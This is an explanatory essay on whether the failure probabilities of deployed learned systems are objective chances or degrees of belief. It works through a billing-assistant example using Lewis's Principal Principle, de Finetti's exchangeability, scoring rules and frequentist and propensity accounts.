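# Failure probabilities of deployed learned systems: objective chances or epistemic credences

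## What a failure probability states, and two ways to read it

A failure probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a machine or program is to go wrong on a given use. Engineers have long given such numbers for valves, brakes and conventional software. Developers now give them for learned systems, such as image classifiers and language models, whose behaviour comes from parameters (weights) fitted to data during training. Philosophers disagree about whether a failure probability describes the system and its surroundings, and so is true or false whatever anyone believes, or expresses how strongly someone expects a failure, given what that person knows. The disagreement is harder to ignore for software, because little of what a program does seems to be a matter of chance.

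Suppose a company has built an assistant on a language model to answer customers' questions about their bills. Before release, its engineers run 10,000 test requests and see no failures. The company expects a million requests a month from the public. One engineer reports that the assistant fails on "at most 3 requests in 10,000", a standard bound at 95 per cent confidence for that many tests without a failure. Her manager has to decide what he has learned from her report.

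### What goes into the number

Reliability engineers measure a system's use in demands, which are occasions on which the system has to act, such as a request for the assistant or perhaps a mile driven for a self-driving car. A failure is an outcome of a demand that breaks a stated requirement. The requirement can cover more than correctness. If the company requires a reply within five seconds, a correct reply after ten is a failure. Two teams with different requirements can therefore report different failure probabilities for the same program without contradicting each other.

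How often the assistant fails also depends on what people ask it. The operational profile, written q(x), is the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use. The University of Washington course page *Operational profiles* defines it as the probability density over the whole input space that best represents how inputs would be selected during the software's lifetime. Engineers can't observe that lifetime before release, so their profile is partly a forecast. The profile still matters because, as Briand (2010) put it in lecture slides on software reliability, tests support statements about reliability in the field only if the test conditions resemble the field.

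The assistant may also give different answers to the same request. Programs often produce this variety with a pseudo-random generator, which turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The per-input failure rate, r(x), is the share of seeds on which the system fails on input x. If nothing in the program is random, r(x) is 0 or 1.

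The failure probability on a demand, p, combines the two:

p = the sum over all x of q(x) × r(x)

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that customers only ever send three requests.

| Request | q(x) | r(x) | q(x) × r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What do I owe?" | 0.9499 | 0 | 0 |
| "Why did my bill go up?" | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| "Split this bill between two tenants" | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

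Here p is 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 requests. Half of the failures come from a request that hardly anyone makes. An assistant with this p would pass all of 10,000 independent tests about 37 per cent of the time, so the engineers' clean run is not very surprising.

If the engineers permanently fix one seed, and with this seed the assistant always fails on the third request and never on the others, the rates r(x) become 0, 0 and 1, and p is still 0.0001. The program now handles a given request the same way every time, so the only remaining uncertainty is which request will arrive.

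### One number, several questions

The manager might ask the engineer whether the next request will fail, what share of next month's requests will fail, or how sure she is of that share. The probability p can look like an answer to each question.

An operator who knows the probability p that a request will fail still can't tell whether the next one will. He can use p to predict the share of requests that fail, which is a frequency. If p is 0.0001 and requests are independent, he should expect about 100 failures in a month with a million requests, and between 80 and 120 in most such months. But the engineer who tested the system doesn't know that p is 0.0001. She has to estimate p from a test run with no failures, and her confidence in any particular value is a separate quantity that this calculation doesn't include.

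Suppose she divides her confidence as follows (the figures are again invented): 60 per cent that p is 0.00001, 30 per cent that it is 0.0001, and 10 per cent that it is 0.0003. Weighting each value by her confidence in it gives 0.000066, which should be her credence that the next request will fail. Under the three values she would expect about 10, 100 or 300 failures a month, and none of them makes a total near 66 likely, so she should not read 0.000066 as a forecast of 66 failures a month.

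### Credence and chance

A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, held on given evidence. The engineer's 60, 30 and 10 per cent are credences, and so is her 0.000066. An objective chance is a probability that holds whatever anyone believes or knows. Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, compares chance with length, since both come in degrees and chance belongs to an event as length belongs to a rigid body. Bradley also notes that, unlike length, chance can't be measured directly. People estimate chances indirectly, mostly by counting how often things happen, and then cite the chances to explain those counts.

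Most philosophers who discuss probability use both notions, chance and credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* separates three: the support that evidence gives a claim (seismological data make a Californian earthquake probable), a person's confidence (it will probably rain this week), and an objective feature of systems in the world (a radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years). The first two concern what someone should think or does think in light of the evidence, and "credence" can refer to either. Suárez's *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling* recounts Ian Hacking's history of the concept, in which probability had both an epistemic and an objective meaning from the start, around 1660. Leibniz already drew a matching distinction between two kinds of possibility. To illustrate, "it is possible that the assistant failed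 last night" expresses the speaker's ignorance, while "it is possible for the assistant to fail" describes the assistant.

David Lewis thought of probability primarily as reasonable partial belief, but he insisted that there is also objective chance. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, he wrote that people have beliefs about chances themselves, such as the chance that a tritium atom will decay within a year. He also distinguished chance from frequency. A coin with a 50 per cent chance of heads on every toss has some chance of producing any proportion of heads, which would be impossible if the chance were simply that proportion. A month with 118 failures therefore doesn't prove that p was 0.000118.

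Engineers call uncertainty aleatory when they attribute it to the process itself, and epistemic when they attribute it to lack of knowledge. In the example, they would call the scatter between 80 and 120 failures aleatory and the doubt about p epistemic. Further testing narrows the doubt about p but does not reduce the scatter. It is harder to say whether the scatter really belongs to the process, because someone who had a list of next month's requests and seeds, and time to run them all beforehand, would know the exact number of failures.

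### Why determinism threatens chance

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state at one time, together with the laws, fixes every later state. In the version that Bradley takes from John Earman, a world is deterministic if every world that has the same laws and agrees with it on all the facts at one time also agrees with it at all other times. Earman also has a more general notion, on which one set of facts fixes another, and this is more useful for software. The weights, the input, the seed and the state of the hardware seem to fix the output, and they could do so for all practical purposes even if atoms decay at random.

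Suppose that an assistant's weights, input, seed and hardware together determine its output, and that it still has a 50 per cent chance of failing on a particular demand. Anything with some chance of happening can happen, so the assistant could either fail or succeed from exactly the same state. The same weights, input, seed and hardware could then lead to two different outputs, which contradicts the assumption that they determine the output. One has to give up either determinism or the 50 per cent chance.

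Incompatibilists deny that there can be chances strictly between 0 and 1 under determinism. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, illustrates the intuition with a horse race. It makes no sense to hold both that one horse is already determined to win the Kentucky Derby and that another has a 1/2 chance of winning it. Lewis was an incompatibilist, and said of reconciling chance with determinism that "it can't be done" (quoted in Glynn 2010, *Deterministic Chance*). According to *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, incompatibilists hold that a coin's chance of heads in a deterministic world is 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it does not. Compatibilists hold that some event in a deterministic world has a chance between 0 and 1, but they need not claim that the coin's chance of heads is 1/2.

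Chances change as events unfold, so it matters which moment a failure probability refers to. Lewis illustrated this with a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42 per cent at the entrance, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad turns, 78 per cent at 11:45, and 100 per cent once she is there. The probability that the assistant fails on a request changes in a similar way. It is 0.0001 before the request arrives, 0.5 once it turns out to be the request to split a bill, and 0 or 1 once the program has its seed. An incompatibilist can call the earlier figures chances if the customer's choice and the drawing of the seed are matters of chance. If the whole world is deterministic, she cannot, and 0.0001 must be either a credence or a proportion of cases whose outcomes were already determined.

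### The Principal Principle

Chance and credence would have little to do with each other if nothing required people to heed the chances. Lewis proposed a rule that does, and called it the Principal Principle. Write Cr for a reasonable person's credence before any evidence has come in, A for an event, and E for the evidence the person then has. The rule is:

Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

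The upright bar means "on the supposition that". If someone is sure that the assistant has a 0.0001 chance of failing on the next request, and everything else they know bears on whether it will fail only by bearing on that chance, their credence that it will fail should be 0.0001.

The rule holds even when a track record seems to conflict with the chance. Lewis asks the reader to imagine being certain that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads while also knowing that it fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. The right credence in heads is still 50 per cent, because the record is relevant to the next toss only as evidence about the chance, and the person is already certain of the chance. When people are uncertain of a chance, as they usually are in practice, their credence in the event should equal the chance they expect, which is the average of the possible chances, weighted by their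 credence in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* derive this from the theorem of total probability. The engineer calculated her 0.000066 this way.

The rule cannot hold for every E. As Schwarz notes in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, if the evidence includes the fact that A did not happen, the laws of probability require a credence of 0 in A, whatever x is. Lewis therefore restricted E to admissible evidence, which affects credence in the outcome only through credence in its chance. He did not fully define admissibility, but he generally counted as admissible all information about history up to the time of the chance, and information about how chances depend on history.

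For example, a coin has landed but is still under someone's hand. Just before the toss, its chance of heads was 50 per cent. A person who has not looked has only evidence that is admissible relative to that time, so her credence in heads should be 50 per cent. A glimpse under the hand or a report from a fairly reliable witness would be inadmissible relative to that time, and either could properly move her credence close to 0 or 1. Lewis held that the past is no longer chancy, so the chance of heads now is 1 or 0, and she does not know which. She gives each possibility half her confidence, so her credence, the average of the two, is still 50 per cent.

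Lewis later amended the rule to handle theories on which the whole pattern of events, including future ones, determines the chances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, the original rule works well enough for particular local events, which surely include a request to a billing assistant.

Jonathan Schaffer used the Principal Principle to argue for incompatibilism, and Glynn sets out the argument before rejecting it. History and the laws are both admissible, and in a deterministic world they jointly entail whether the event happens. Anyone who conditioned on them would therefore have a credence of 1 or 0, so by the Principal Principle the chance is 1 or 0 too. The assistant's weights, input and seed are all part of history by the time the program starts to run. Anyone who says the chance is 0.0001 at that moment needs a reason for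 leaving them out of E. Glynn's reason is that chances are relative to a level of description, and that the laws of sciences such as genetics supply chances at their own level even if the underlying particles are deterministic.

### Two readings of the engineer's bound

Read as a claim about chance, "at most 3 failures in 10,000" means that p is no higher than 0.0003. Whether that is true depends on the weights, the requirement, the customers' habits and how the program draws its seeds. The engineer's tests are evidence about it. Her 95 per cent describes how reliable the test method is, not the chance that p lies below the bound.

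If the sentence is a claim about credence, it describes how confident she is, after 10,000 clean tests, that failures will stay at or below that share. Deriving that confidence from the test method's 95 per cent requires assumptions about what she believed before the tests. A colleague who has seen a similar assistant misbehave may assign a different probability to the same program, even if the two agree on every fact they have both observed.

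Both readings can lead the manager to budget for up to about 300 failures a month, but they differ on whether the engineer was wrong. Suppose the first month brings 450 failures. A count that high would have been almost impossible if p had been 0.0003 or less, so either the claim about chance was false or the customers were asking different things from what the testers had asked. The credence may still have been reasonable when the engineer wrote it down.

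## Failure probabilities as degrees of belief

Some philosophers and statisticians read the engineer's figure as a credence and also hold that there is no objective chance of failure for it to match. In their view, she loses nothing by giving up the idea of such a chance.

### Laplace, Jaynes and de Finetti

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic reason for treating probabilities as degrees of belief in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence that knows the position of every body in the universe and all the forces acting on them, and can work out what follows. It would be certain of everything, so it would have no use for probabilities. People need them because they know something about an event's causes, but not enough to be certain. The philosopher Barry Loewer restated this reasoning in modern terms, without endorsing it, in a passage that Ismael cites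 in *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009). If the laws and the initial conditions entail every fact, Loewer wrote, "there is no further fact for a probability statement to be about".

Adding the line "the chance of failure was 0.0001" to a complete record of the billing assistant's next month would not change any other entry.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that people who speak of chances mistake their own ignorance for a property of the thing they are ignorant about. He called this the mind projection fallacy. Suppose a colleague ran tomorrow's first request last night, with the seed it will have tomorrow, and saw the assistant fail. He is now almost sure of a failure, while the engineer's credence is still 0.0001. The program is the same for both of them, so their credences differ because they know different things. Defenders of chance can accept this, since they agree that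 credences vary with information, but they add that the failure may also have an objective chance.

In the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974), the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti wrote that "probability does not exist" and compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether and witches. He held that a probability is one person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets that person would accept. An engineer with a credence of 0.2 that a request will fail regards 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. De Finetti's argument does not depend on determinism. He thought that no one's reasoning needs objective chances, whatever the laws of physics are like.

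### Schaffer's argument from the roles of chance

Laplace reasons that there are no chances because the past and the laws settle everything. A compatibilist will object to that inference, which Jonathan Schaffer tried to justify in "Deterministic Chance?" (2007). Many quantities obey the mathematical rules of probability, including the shares of a cut cake, so Schaffer asked what else a quantity must do to count as a chance. According to Glynn, his answer was six connections between chance and other things.

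| Connection | What it requires of a chance |
|---|---|
| Credence | It guides belief, as the Principal Principle states |
| Possibility | If an event has some chance of happening, it can happen, given the actual history and laws |
| Futurity | It is 0 or 1 for events in the past |
| Intrinsicness | It stays the same if someone repeats the set-up exactly |
| Lawhood | It follows from the history and the laws |
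| Causation | It helps to bring the outcome about |

Let A be the claim that the assistant fails on a certain request, H the complete history of the world up to a moment before the reply, and L the laws of nature. Suppose the world is deterministic but the chance of A, written ch(A), is strictly between 0 and 1. Schaffer derives a contradiction from three of the six connections.

The history H and the laws L are admissible evidence, and together they determine whether the assistant fails (A). The credence Cr(A | H and L) is therefore 1 or 0, and by the Principal Principle so is the chance ch(A).

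If ch(A) is above 0, A must be true in some possible world with the same history H and laws L as the actual one. But every world that shares H and L has the same outcome as the actual world, so that outcome has a chance of 1 and the other has a chance of 0.

Lawhood requires that if ch(A) = x, then H and L entail that ch(A) = x. Schaffer holds that the laws of a deterministic world yield outcomes and never intermediate chances. In such a world, H and L can therefore entail only chances of 0 or 1.

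Schaffer sees no conflict between determinism and the other three connections, and Bradley doubts that those three are part of every concept of chance. On intrinsicness, Bradley borrows the example of a biased coin tossed on the Moon. The bias would probably matter less in the weaker gravity, so the chance of heads belongs to the coin together with its surroundings. The assistant's failure probability likewise belongs to the program together with its customers, because p depends on q(x).

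Schaffer argues that in a deterministic world, a function that gives only 0s and 1s satisfies all six connections, and he concludes that this function is the chance function there. He classes other probabilities, such as those physicists calculate for gases, as epistemic.

The three derivations are valid, so critics have to dispute the premises. Compatibilists such as Glynn do this by defining "history" and "laws" at a higher level of description. The conclusion also depends on determinism holding for the whole world. Schaffer does not deny that there are chances in an indeterministic world, and if physics is indeterministic in a way that affects what customers type, 0.0001 could still be a chance before the request arrives. De Finetti needs a different argument because he rejects chances in indeterministic worlds too.

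### An unknown failure rate without chances

Engineers routinely say they are estimating a system's unknown failure rate. If there are no objective chances, they seem to be estimating something that doesn't exist. De Finetti answered this problem with a theorem about people whose beliefs have a certain symmetry.

A person's credences about a series of demands are exchangeable if they depend on the number of failures but not their order. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) uses the example of drawing marbles from an urn. Someone with exchangeable beliefs thinks "red, blue, red" is exactly as likely as "blue, red, red". Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. If she treated the draws as independent, seeing a hundred red marbles in a row would not change her credence about the next one, whereas exchangeable beliefs allow her to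 learn from them.

Let Xᵢ be 1 if demand i fails and 0 if it does not, and suppose that a person's credences are exchangeable over an endless series of demands. De Finetti's representation theorem states that there is then exactly one probability distribution μ, over numbers θ between 0 and 1, such that for every series of n outcomes with k failures among them

Cr(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

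The expression θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of that series if every demand fails independently with probability θ. The integral averages it over all values of θ, weighted by μ. Anyone with exchangeable beliefs therefore reasons exactly as if each demand had the same unknown chance of failure θ, and as if μ were her credence about that chance. She started only with beliefs about failures and successes, and θ and μ follow from those beliefs by the theorem. The theorem also implies that she is certain the share of failures would converge in the long run, and that μ is her credence about the limit. She can call that limit the unknown failure rate without believing in objective chances.

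To see the formula at work, take an engineer whose μ puts half its weight on a rate of 0.1 and half on 0.3. Her credences for the first two demands are these:

| First demand | Second demand | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.05 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.15 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.65 |

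The two middle rows are equal because her credence doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes. Her credence that the first demand fails is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2. If it does fail, her credence that the second will fail too is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25.

An engineer who believes in chances reaches the same figures in a different way. She starts with equal credence in two possible chances, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. A failure is three times as likely under a chance of 0.3 as under 0.1, so after seeing one she gives 0.3 a credence of 0.75 and 0.1 a credence of 0.25. The new average is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25. The two engineers would make the same forecasts and accept the same bets after any number of demands. They disagree only about whether 0.1 and 0.3 are possible properties of the system.

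The theorem can fail for short series. Suppose a tester knows that exactly one of two requests will fail but not which. Her beliefs are exchangeable, but no μ reproduces them, because any μ gives some credence to two failures or to two successes. Herrmann, replying to a commenter, points out that a finite exchangeable series is always equivalent to a mixture of draws without replacement, and that the difference from de Finetti's formula shrinks as the series grows. For a service expected to receive a million requests a month, the difference hardly matters.

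Exchangeability is a judgement, and it can be a poor one. If the company changes its tariffs and customers start asking new questions, the engineer should not treat requests from before and after the change as interchangeable. A believer in objective chances would say the chance of failure may have changed, while de Finetti would say the engineer now has a reason to distinguish the two groups. On either view, she should be wary of applying the old test results to the new requests.

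The theorem also does not rule out chances. Herrmann and colleagues lean towards the view that chances do not exist, but claim only that people can do without them in ordinary statistical reasoning. They allow that chances may exist in quantum mechanics, where some theories include randomness in the fundamental laws.

### Why not any number would do

A failure probability that expresses only someone's belief is still subject to constraints. De Finetti's minimum requirement was coherence, which means that a person's credences must not commit them to bets that lose money however things turn out. Verma, in *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explains this with a forecaster who names two fair prices for one bet. Suppose the forecaster regards both 10 cents and 30 cents as fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next request fails. An opponent can buy the ticket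 from him for 10 cents and sell it back for 30, gaining 20 cents whether or not the request fails. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and a person can avoid one only if their credences obey the rules of probability.

The salesman passes this test if he gives failure a credence of one in a billion and success the remainder, because nobody can then make a Dutch book against him. Jaynes also required that two people with the same information assign the same probabilities, but he needed further principles to determine which ones.

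Outcomes provide a stricter test. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the requests to which she gives a 25 per cent probability of failure, about a quarter do fail. Statisticians also use scoring rules, which charge a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The Brier score charges (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Someone with credence c who announces p expects a penalty of

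(p − c)² + c(1 − c)

A forecaster's expected penalty is smallest when p = c, so she expects to do best by announcing the probability she believes. If a quarter of all requests fail, a forecaster who always announces 0.25 has an average penalty of 0.1875 per request, and one who always announces 0.01 has an average penalty of 0.2451.

The choice of scoring rule matters when failures are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 fails and a forecaster announces a probability of 0.001, ten times too high. Over a million requests, her Brier penalty is less than 1 per cent higher than if she had announced 0.0001. The logarithmic rule penalises each forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, and under this rule her penalty is about 66 per cent higher.

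People who start from different credences also tend to agree once they share enough evidence. The engineer with equal credence in 0.1 and 0.3 starts with a credence of 0.2 in a failure on the next demand. A more optimistic colleague, who gives the lower rate 90 per cent, starts at 0.12. After 20 demands with 6 failures they are at 0.29 and 0.24, and after 100 demands with 30 failures both are at 0.30. This happens only because both treat the demands as exchangeable and neither excludes the higher rate. Someone who gave 0.3 no credence would never move towards it. Agreement also takes far more data when failures are as rare as one in 10,000.

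A single credence is therefore hard to criticise, but a person who keeps making forecasts can have a bad record. De Finetti's followers can call the salesman's forecasts bad on these grounds without saying that he misjudged a chance.

### Machine learning without a true distribution

Machine learning researchers usually write as if there were an objective chance for the model to find. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty through a probability model that links inputs to outputs, and describes learning this probability model as learning the truth. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a learner's prediction as an estimate of a "ground-truth conditional probability". Both papers assume a true distribution behind the data.

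*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), rejects the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It argues that the division misdescribes both the goal of learning and how to define and measure epistemic uncertainty. Verma's essay of almost the same title argues for this position at length.

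Verma's argument about the goal draws on learning theory. A training method chooses a predictor from a limited set, called the hypothesis class, and the theory counts it as successful if that predictor does nearly as well on new cases as the best one in the set. The method could also recover the true distribution only if the class contained it, and nobody can check that it does. Verma also objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as distance from the true distribution, because a learner who could measure that distance would already know the true distribution and should simply state it.

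The objection about measurement is too strong if it covers every statement about distance from an unknown value. The engineer in the billing example bounded p at 0.0003 after 10,000 failure-free tests, without knowing p. But her bound rested on assumptions, including that test requests and later requests come from one fixed distribution, and Verma can fairly reply that the tests don't establish this.

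The ICML paper's replacement is a game between a forecaster and a Sceptic who bets at the forecaster's prices. Coherence protects the forecaster from a sure loss. He is calibrated relative to a class of tests if no Sceptic limited to those tests can keep making money from him. In Verma's example, a forecaster announces a 0.5 probability of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 80 per cent of summer days and 20 per cent of winter days. A Sceptic who ignores the season can't profit, but one who knows it bets on rain in summer and against it in winter. If he stakes 60 per cent of his money each day at these even odds, his money doubles about every four days in the long run.

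A forecast of 0.0001 for every request to the billing assistant has the same weakness. A Sceptic who bets without reading the requests can't exploit it, but one who reads them would wait for a request to split a bill between two tenants and then pay 0.0001 for a bet worth 0.5. Both forecasts are right on average but bad for anyone who can tell the cases apart. Verma also warns that a forecaster who has never lost money may have faced only weak Sceptics.

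Someone who believes only in credences can still get much of what engineers want from the division. In the worked case, the variance of the first outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Of this, 0.15 is the average variance that would remain if the engineer knew the rate, and 0.01 comes from her uncertainty about whether the rate is 0.1 or 0.3. Observing more outcomes of the same kind can remove only the 0.01. She can therefore tell her manager how much further testing would help without treating the 0.15 as a property of the world. Reading the requests might reduce the 0.15 too, which is why Verma regards uncertainty in practical machine learning as reducible by the right kind of knowledge.

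Low uncertainty of this kind doesn't make a model reliable. Verma describes several networks trained on handwritten digits that might all classify a picture of a shirt as a 3. They would all be wrong, even though there is no disagreement between them that training on more digits could reduce.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) also holds that all probabilities are constructed and depend on a model, including those scientists ascribe to physical processes. It cites the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork's worry that without a definition of probability for such predictions, nobody knows what an ideal algorithm should achieve. The ICML paper's approach has no single ideal, because the standard depends on which tests a forecast must pass.

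### The loaded die

Suppose that a die lands on six about 30 per cent of the time because of a hidden weight that nobody knows about. Everyone's credence in a six is 1/6, as it should be given their evidence. Yet it seems false that the probability of a six is 1/6, even before anyone rolls the die. A learned system can be in the same position if its training has left a fault that no test has found.

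De Finetti's followers can accept that the die is unfair because its weight is off centre, and that this was a physical fact before anybody knew it. They can add that anyone who learned of the weight should raise their credence in a six, and that anyone who rolled the die often enough would do the same. But they deny that the weight gives the die a further property, a 0.3 chance of landing on six.

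If probabilities are degrees of belief, it is harder to explain why a die keeps landing on six at about the same rate, since nobody's ignorance makes it do so. Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, developed this point into a criterion. If the high probability of some kind of event explains why such events happen so often, and the events do not depend on what anyone believes, then the probability is objective.

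Emery illustrates the criterion with two cases. In the first, a physicist notices that a neighbour's cat is usually under the porch when it rains. She concludes that the cat is very likely to be there in the rain, but this probability does not explain why the cat is there. The cat is there because it dislikes getting wet. In the second, the physicist sends silver atoms through magnets, and most of them are deflected upwards. Emery assumes a version of quantum mechanics with indeterministic laws, in which no hidden feature separates the atoms that go up from those that go down. The only explanation left is that atoms prepared in this way are very likely to go up. Emery holds that a pattern that persists over many experiments needs some explanation, so this probability is a chance.

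The criterion can also yield chances under determinism. Ice melts in lukewarm water, although the laws of classical mechanics allow rare arrangements of molecules from which it would grow instead. Physicists explain why nobody sees the ice grow by saying that such arrangements are extremely unlikely. Emery argues that this explanation needs objective probabilities, because observers' evidence does not affect what the water does. She does not claim that prediction needs them too. People could use rational credences to predict what the water will do, so the usefulness of a failure probability in planning is not evidence that it is a chance.

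Those who treat these probabilities as degrees of belief reply that the physical facts alone explain the outcomes. The exact starting positions and velocities of the molecules, together with the physical laws, explain why this ice melted, a reply Emery credits to Schaffer and Roman Frigg. Likewise, the die's hidden weight and the details of each throw explain every six. Emery answers that scientists have long used probabilities to explain such patterns, so the default view is that probabilities do explain them. Scientific practice is some evidence for that view, but those who hold the degree-of-belief view can say that scientists use the probability as shorthand for physical facts too numerous to list.

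Many failures of learned systems resemble the cat. If the assistant usually fails when customers ask it to split a bill, the reason may be that its training data held few such requests, and a probability adds nothing to that explanation. Failures that depend on the seed are harder for the believer to explain. In the example, the assistant fails on this request for half of all seeds. Last month's seeds explain each of last month's failures, but next month the seeds will be different and about half of these requests will fail again. The fact that half of the possible seeds lead to failure doesn't fully explain this pattern, because the program could draw mostly from the other half. The seeds it draws must also be spread evenly over the two halves each month. A believer has to treat that even spread as a further physical fact, with causes in the hardware and the code that draws the seeds. By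 Emery's criterion, the high probability of an even spread is a chance if it explains why the even spread recurs.

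## Chance as frequency, propensity or best summary

Anyone who thinks a failure probability can describe the world has to say what it describes. The oldest proposal is that it describes how often the system fails.

### Counting actual failures

According to finite frequentism, the probability of failure is the share of failures among the demands that a system actually receives. Suppose the company withdraws its billing assistant straight after the 10,000 clean tests and nobody ever runs it again. The assistant never failed, so on this view its failure probability was exactly 0, even though half of all seeds would have made it fail on a request to split a bill.

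Suppose a hundred companies each run a copy of this assistant for 10,000 requests, with customers like those in the example, so that p as calculated from q(x) and r(x) is 0.0001. About 37 of the copies will not fail, another 37 will fail once, and about 18 will fail twice. A finite frequentist who considers each copy separately must assign these groups failure probabilities of 0, 0.0001 and 0.0002, although all the copies run the same program for the same kind of customer. She can get a figure of about 0.0001 by pooling the copies, but she then has to justify that choice of cases.

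Hájek (1996), in *"Mises Redux" — Redux*, gives fifteen arguments against finite frequentism. One problem is that, on this view, a coin tossed only once must have a chance of heads of 0 or 1, and a coin never tossed has no defined chance of heads. Schwarz (2014), in *Best System Approaches to Chance*, points out that if a radium atom's chance of decaying within 1,600 years is exactly 50 per cent, the view implies that exactly half of all radium atoms decay in that time, which oddly requires the number of radium atoms to be even.

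The finite version does suit the manager's budget, because he pays for actual failures. For a busy service, the share of requests that fail will also probably be close to p. If p is 0.0001 and the assistant answers 12 million requests in a year, the share will most likely lie between 0.000094 and 0.000106. The share and p can differ widely only for short-lived systems and for failures so rare that none may occur while the system is in use.

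### An endless run of requests

The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as the limit of a frequency. If k(n) is the number of failures in the first n requests of an endless series, then

p = the limit of k(n)/n as n grows without end

This means that for any margin, however small, the share of failures eventually comes within that margin of p and stays there. The withdrawn assistant can now have a failure probability above 0, because the definition concerns how often it would fail if requests kept coming forever.

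An endless run of billing requests will never take place, since it would outlast the company, its customers and its hardware, and it is unclear what would happen in it. Empiricists liked frequentism because people can count frequencies, and Hájek complains that an appeal to hypothetical runs has "left empiricism behind". The 10,000 clean tests also do not constrain p unless one assumes that they are typical of the rest of the run, because the assistant could pass its first 10,000 requests and then fail on every later one.

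The limiting frequency of failure also depends on the order of the requests. An endless log in which one request in 10,000 fails contains infinitely many failures and infinitely many successes. Listing them alternately would make the frequency of failure converge to 1/2 without changing any outcome. Hájek's *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* gives the example of a coin tossed repeatedly on a train that moves back and forth along a track. In order of time, the tosses repeat the pattern heads, heads, tails, so the limiting frequency of heads is 2/3. In order of position from west to east, the same tosses alternate between heads and tails, so the limit is 1/2.

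Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, defends frequentism against these objections. He answers the train example by saying that probabilities belong to trials in the order they happen, or to random draws from them, so nobody may sort the results by position first. He also thinks the complaint about hypothetical runs would count against much of physics. Textbooks, for example, define the electric field at a point by the force that would act on a tiny charge placed there, whether or not one is present.

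Vervoort's own definition does not require an infinite run of trials. An outcome has probability P, with precision δ, if people can repeat an experiment under the same conditions and the share of trials with that outcome settles between P − δ and P + δ. He calls this frequency stabilisation. It happens in many systems but not all, and he denies that there is a probability where it doesn't. The withdrawn assistant can still have a failure probability, since the company could run it again.

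The 10,000 tests are too few to show the assistant's failure rate settling near 0.0001. In runs of that length, the number of failures averages 1 and typically varies by about 1, so δ would be about as large as P. In runs of a million requests, the number averages 100 and typically varies by about 10, so δ would be about a tenth of P.

The new definition also has a difficulty. Vervoort quotes the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who wrote that over many repetitions one can be "practically certain" that the frequency will be very close to the probability. A million requests without a failure are possible when p is 0.0001, but the probability is less than 1 in 10⁴³. Anyone who rules out this result as practically impossible relies on that second probability. A frequentist who explains the second probability as the frequency of such results among many runs of a million requests needs a third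 probability to rule out a freakish set of runs.

### The disposition of a whole arrangement

Frequentists such as von Mises and Vervoort also assign no probability to the next request taken by itself, because they apply probability only to what people can repeat. Karl Popper abandoned frequentism because of such single cases. He imagined a long series of throws of a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The share of sixes in the series is 1/4, but on the throws of the fair die the probability of a six is surely 1/6. Popper concluded that probability belongs to the conditions that produce an outcome, and he called it a propensity, a disposition of the whole experimental arrangement.

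The withdrawn assistant could have had a failure propensity of 0.0001 throughout its 10,000 failure-free tests, just as a rope has a breaking strength even if nobody ever overloads it. The tests were evidence about the propensity, but they did not make it 0.

Some propensity theorists say that each single trial has a disposition, of some strength, to produce a given outcome. Others say that a propensity is a disposition to produce certain frequencies over many repetitions. These versions give different answers once the program has drawn its seed. On the single-case version, the seed is part of the arrangement for this trial, so if the computer is deterministic, the propensity to fail is 0 or 1. On the long-run version, repeating the arrangement means sending the same kind of request with a new seed each time, so the propensity to fail on a request to split a bill can be 0.5 even if every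 run is deterministic.

The weights alone have no failure propensity, since p also depends on the customers. Vervoort divides a chance experiment into the object under test (a die, for example), whatever sets it going (the hand) and whatever registers the result (the table). For the assistant, the object is the model with its weights, sampling settings, standing instructions and the billing database it consults. The customers and the seed generator set it going, and whoever checks the replies registers the result. Changing any of these can change the failure rate. If testers wrote the 10,000 requests themselves, they tested a different arrangement from the one customers will use.

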